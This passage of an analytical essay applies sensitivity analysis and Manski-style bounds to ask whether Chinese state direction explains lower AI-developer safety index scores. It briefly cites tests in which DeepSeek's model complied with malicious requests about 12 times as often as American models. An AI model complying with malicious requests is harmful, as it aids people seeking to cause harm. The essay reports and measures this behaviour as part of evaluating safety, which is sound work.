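Leaving out companies deals with one confounder that we can measure. For confounders we can't measure, sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to erase a result. The method goes back to the dispute over smoking. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) describes how, in 1959, Cornfield and colleagues answered the suggestion that something else about smokers caused their lung cancer. Suppose smokers get the disease nine times as often as other people. If smoking is harmless and a gene explains the difference, the gene must be at least nine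 times as common among smokers as among other people. If no such gene is likely to exist, smoking probably causes cancer.

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, extended this reasoning to hidden factors of any kind and number. Let *a* be how many times as common the factor is among smokers, and *b* how many times it multiplies the risk of cancer. The largest ratio that the factor can produce by itself is:

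*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

A gene that was nine times as common among smokers and multiplied their risk by nine could produce a ratio of only 4.8. If *a* and *b* were equal, each would have to be about 17.5 to produce the full ratio of nine. This is why a strong association can remain credible despite considerable doubt about hidden factors.

Defenders of the smoking result could argue that no gene was common enough among smokers and rare enough among everyone else to explain it, but that defence doesn't work for China. American chip export controls and one-party rule each apply to every Chinese developer and to no American one, so *a* is infinite and the formula reduces to *b*. Either could therefore explain a difference in safety between the two countries if it affected safety strongly enough.

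In CAISI's 2025 tests, for example, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with malicious requests about 12 times as often as the American models. To explain this without state direction, some other condition would have to make compliance about 12 times as likely. A chip shortage seems unlikely to have an effect that large, though a late start more plausibly could.

To explain the whole gap on the index, the other differences would have to lower Chinese scores by a total of 1.04 points. Factors that strong exist. Anthropic and xAI, both American, differ by 2.01 points, and Mistral scores 1.45 points below the American average without China's system of state direction. xAI's score fell by 0.58 in a year, although some of the indicators and reviewers also changed. These comparisons make the gap easy to explain without state direction, though they don't prove that such factors lowered the Chinese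 scores.

Chance alone might explain the Chinese scores. *Sensitivity Analysis of Causal Treatment Effect Estimation for Clustered Observational Data* (2023) points out that if a result's margin of error already includes zero effect, no hidden factor is needed to explain it away. The Chinese scores are such a result, according to the rank test on all nine companies.

Researchers can also use measured confounders to estimate the effect of unmeasured ones. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding via Effect Extrapolation* (2021) proposes removing measured confounders at random, tracking how the estimate changes, and projecting what it would be if the analysis included every confounder, including unmeasured ones. This requires a long list of measured confounders. For AI developers, we have one reasonable measure, capability. Adjusting for it reduced the gap from 1.04 to between 0.03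 and 0.57, depending on how we ranked the companies. Since one confounder had an effect that large, the remaining ones could easily change the gap's sign.

### What the data allow without further assumptions

Sensitivity analysis tests how easily an estimate could be overturned. We can instead calculate bounds on the possible effects by replacing whatever we can't observe with the most extreme values it could have. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach around 1990.

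On the index, where higher scores mean better practice, the Chinese companies average 0.74 under their present system. We don't know what they would average if China left AI to the market, but it would have to be between 0 and 4.3, the limits of the scale. The effect of state direction on their score is the difference between the two averages, so it lies between −3.56 (0.74 − 4.3) and +0.74 (0.74 − 0). That range is as wide as the whole scale, and without further assumptions it always includes zero. Grading the Chinese companies more accurately would move the range without narrowing it.

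Only assumptions about the missing score can narrow it.

| Assumption about the same Chinese companies under market direction | Possible effect of state direction on their average |
|---|---|
| None | −3.56 to +0.74 |
| They would score no higher than the American average | −1.04 to +0.74 |
| They would score between Mistral and Anthropic | −1.92 to +0.41 |
| They would score between Mistral and the American average | −1.04 to +0.41 |
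| They would match the average for Meta, xAI and Mistral | −0.03 |

It is fairly plausible that Chinese developers would score no higher than the American average without state direction, because one-party rule and a late start would probably still hold their scores down. If so, state direction lowered their scores by at most 1.04, the raw gap. But the chip controls might have raised or lowered their scores, so this assumption can't be relied on. The last assumption gives a single figure only because it uses a guess for the missing score.

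Without assumptions, the possible effect of state direction on American developers' scores ranges from −1.78 to +2.52. The index data are therefore consistent with either outcome if the American government adopted it: state direction could ruin developers' safety practice or more than double their score.

The range is even wider for misalignment risk because nobody has measured the present risk from either country's AI, whereas each country's index score under its present system is known. On a scale from 0 to 100, the effect of state direction on that risk could be anything from −100 to +100.
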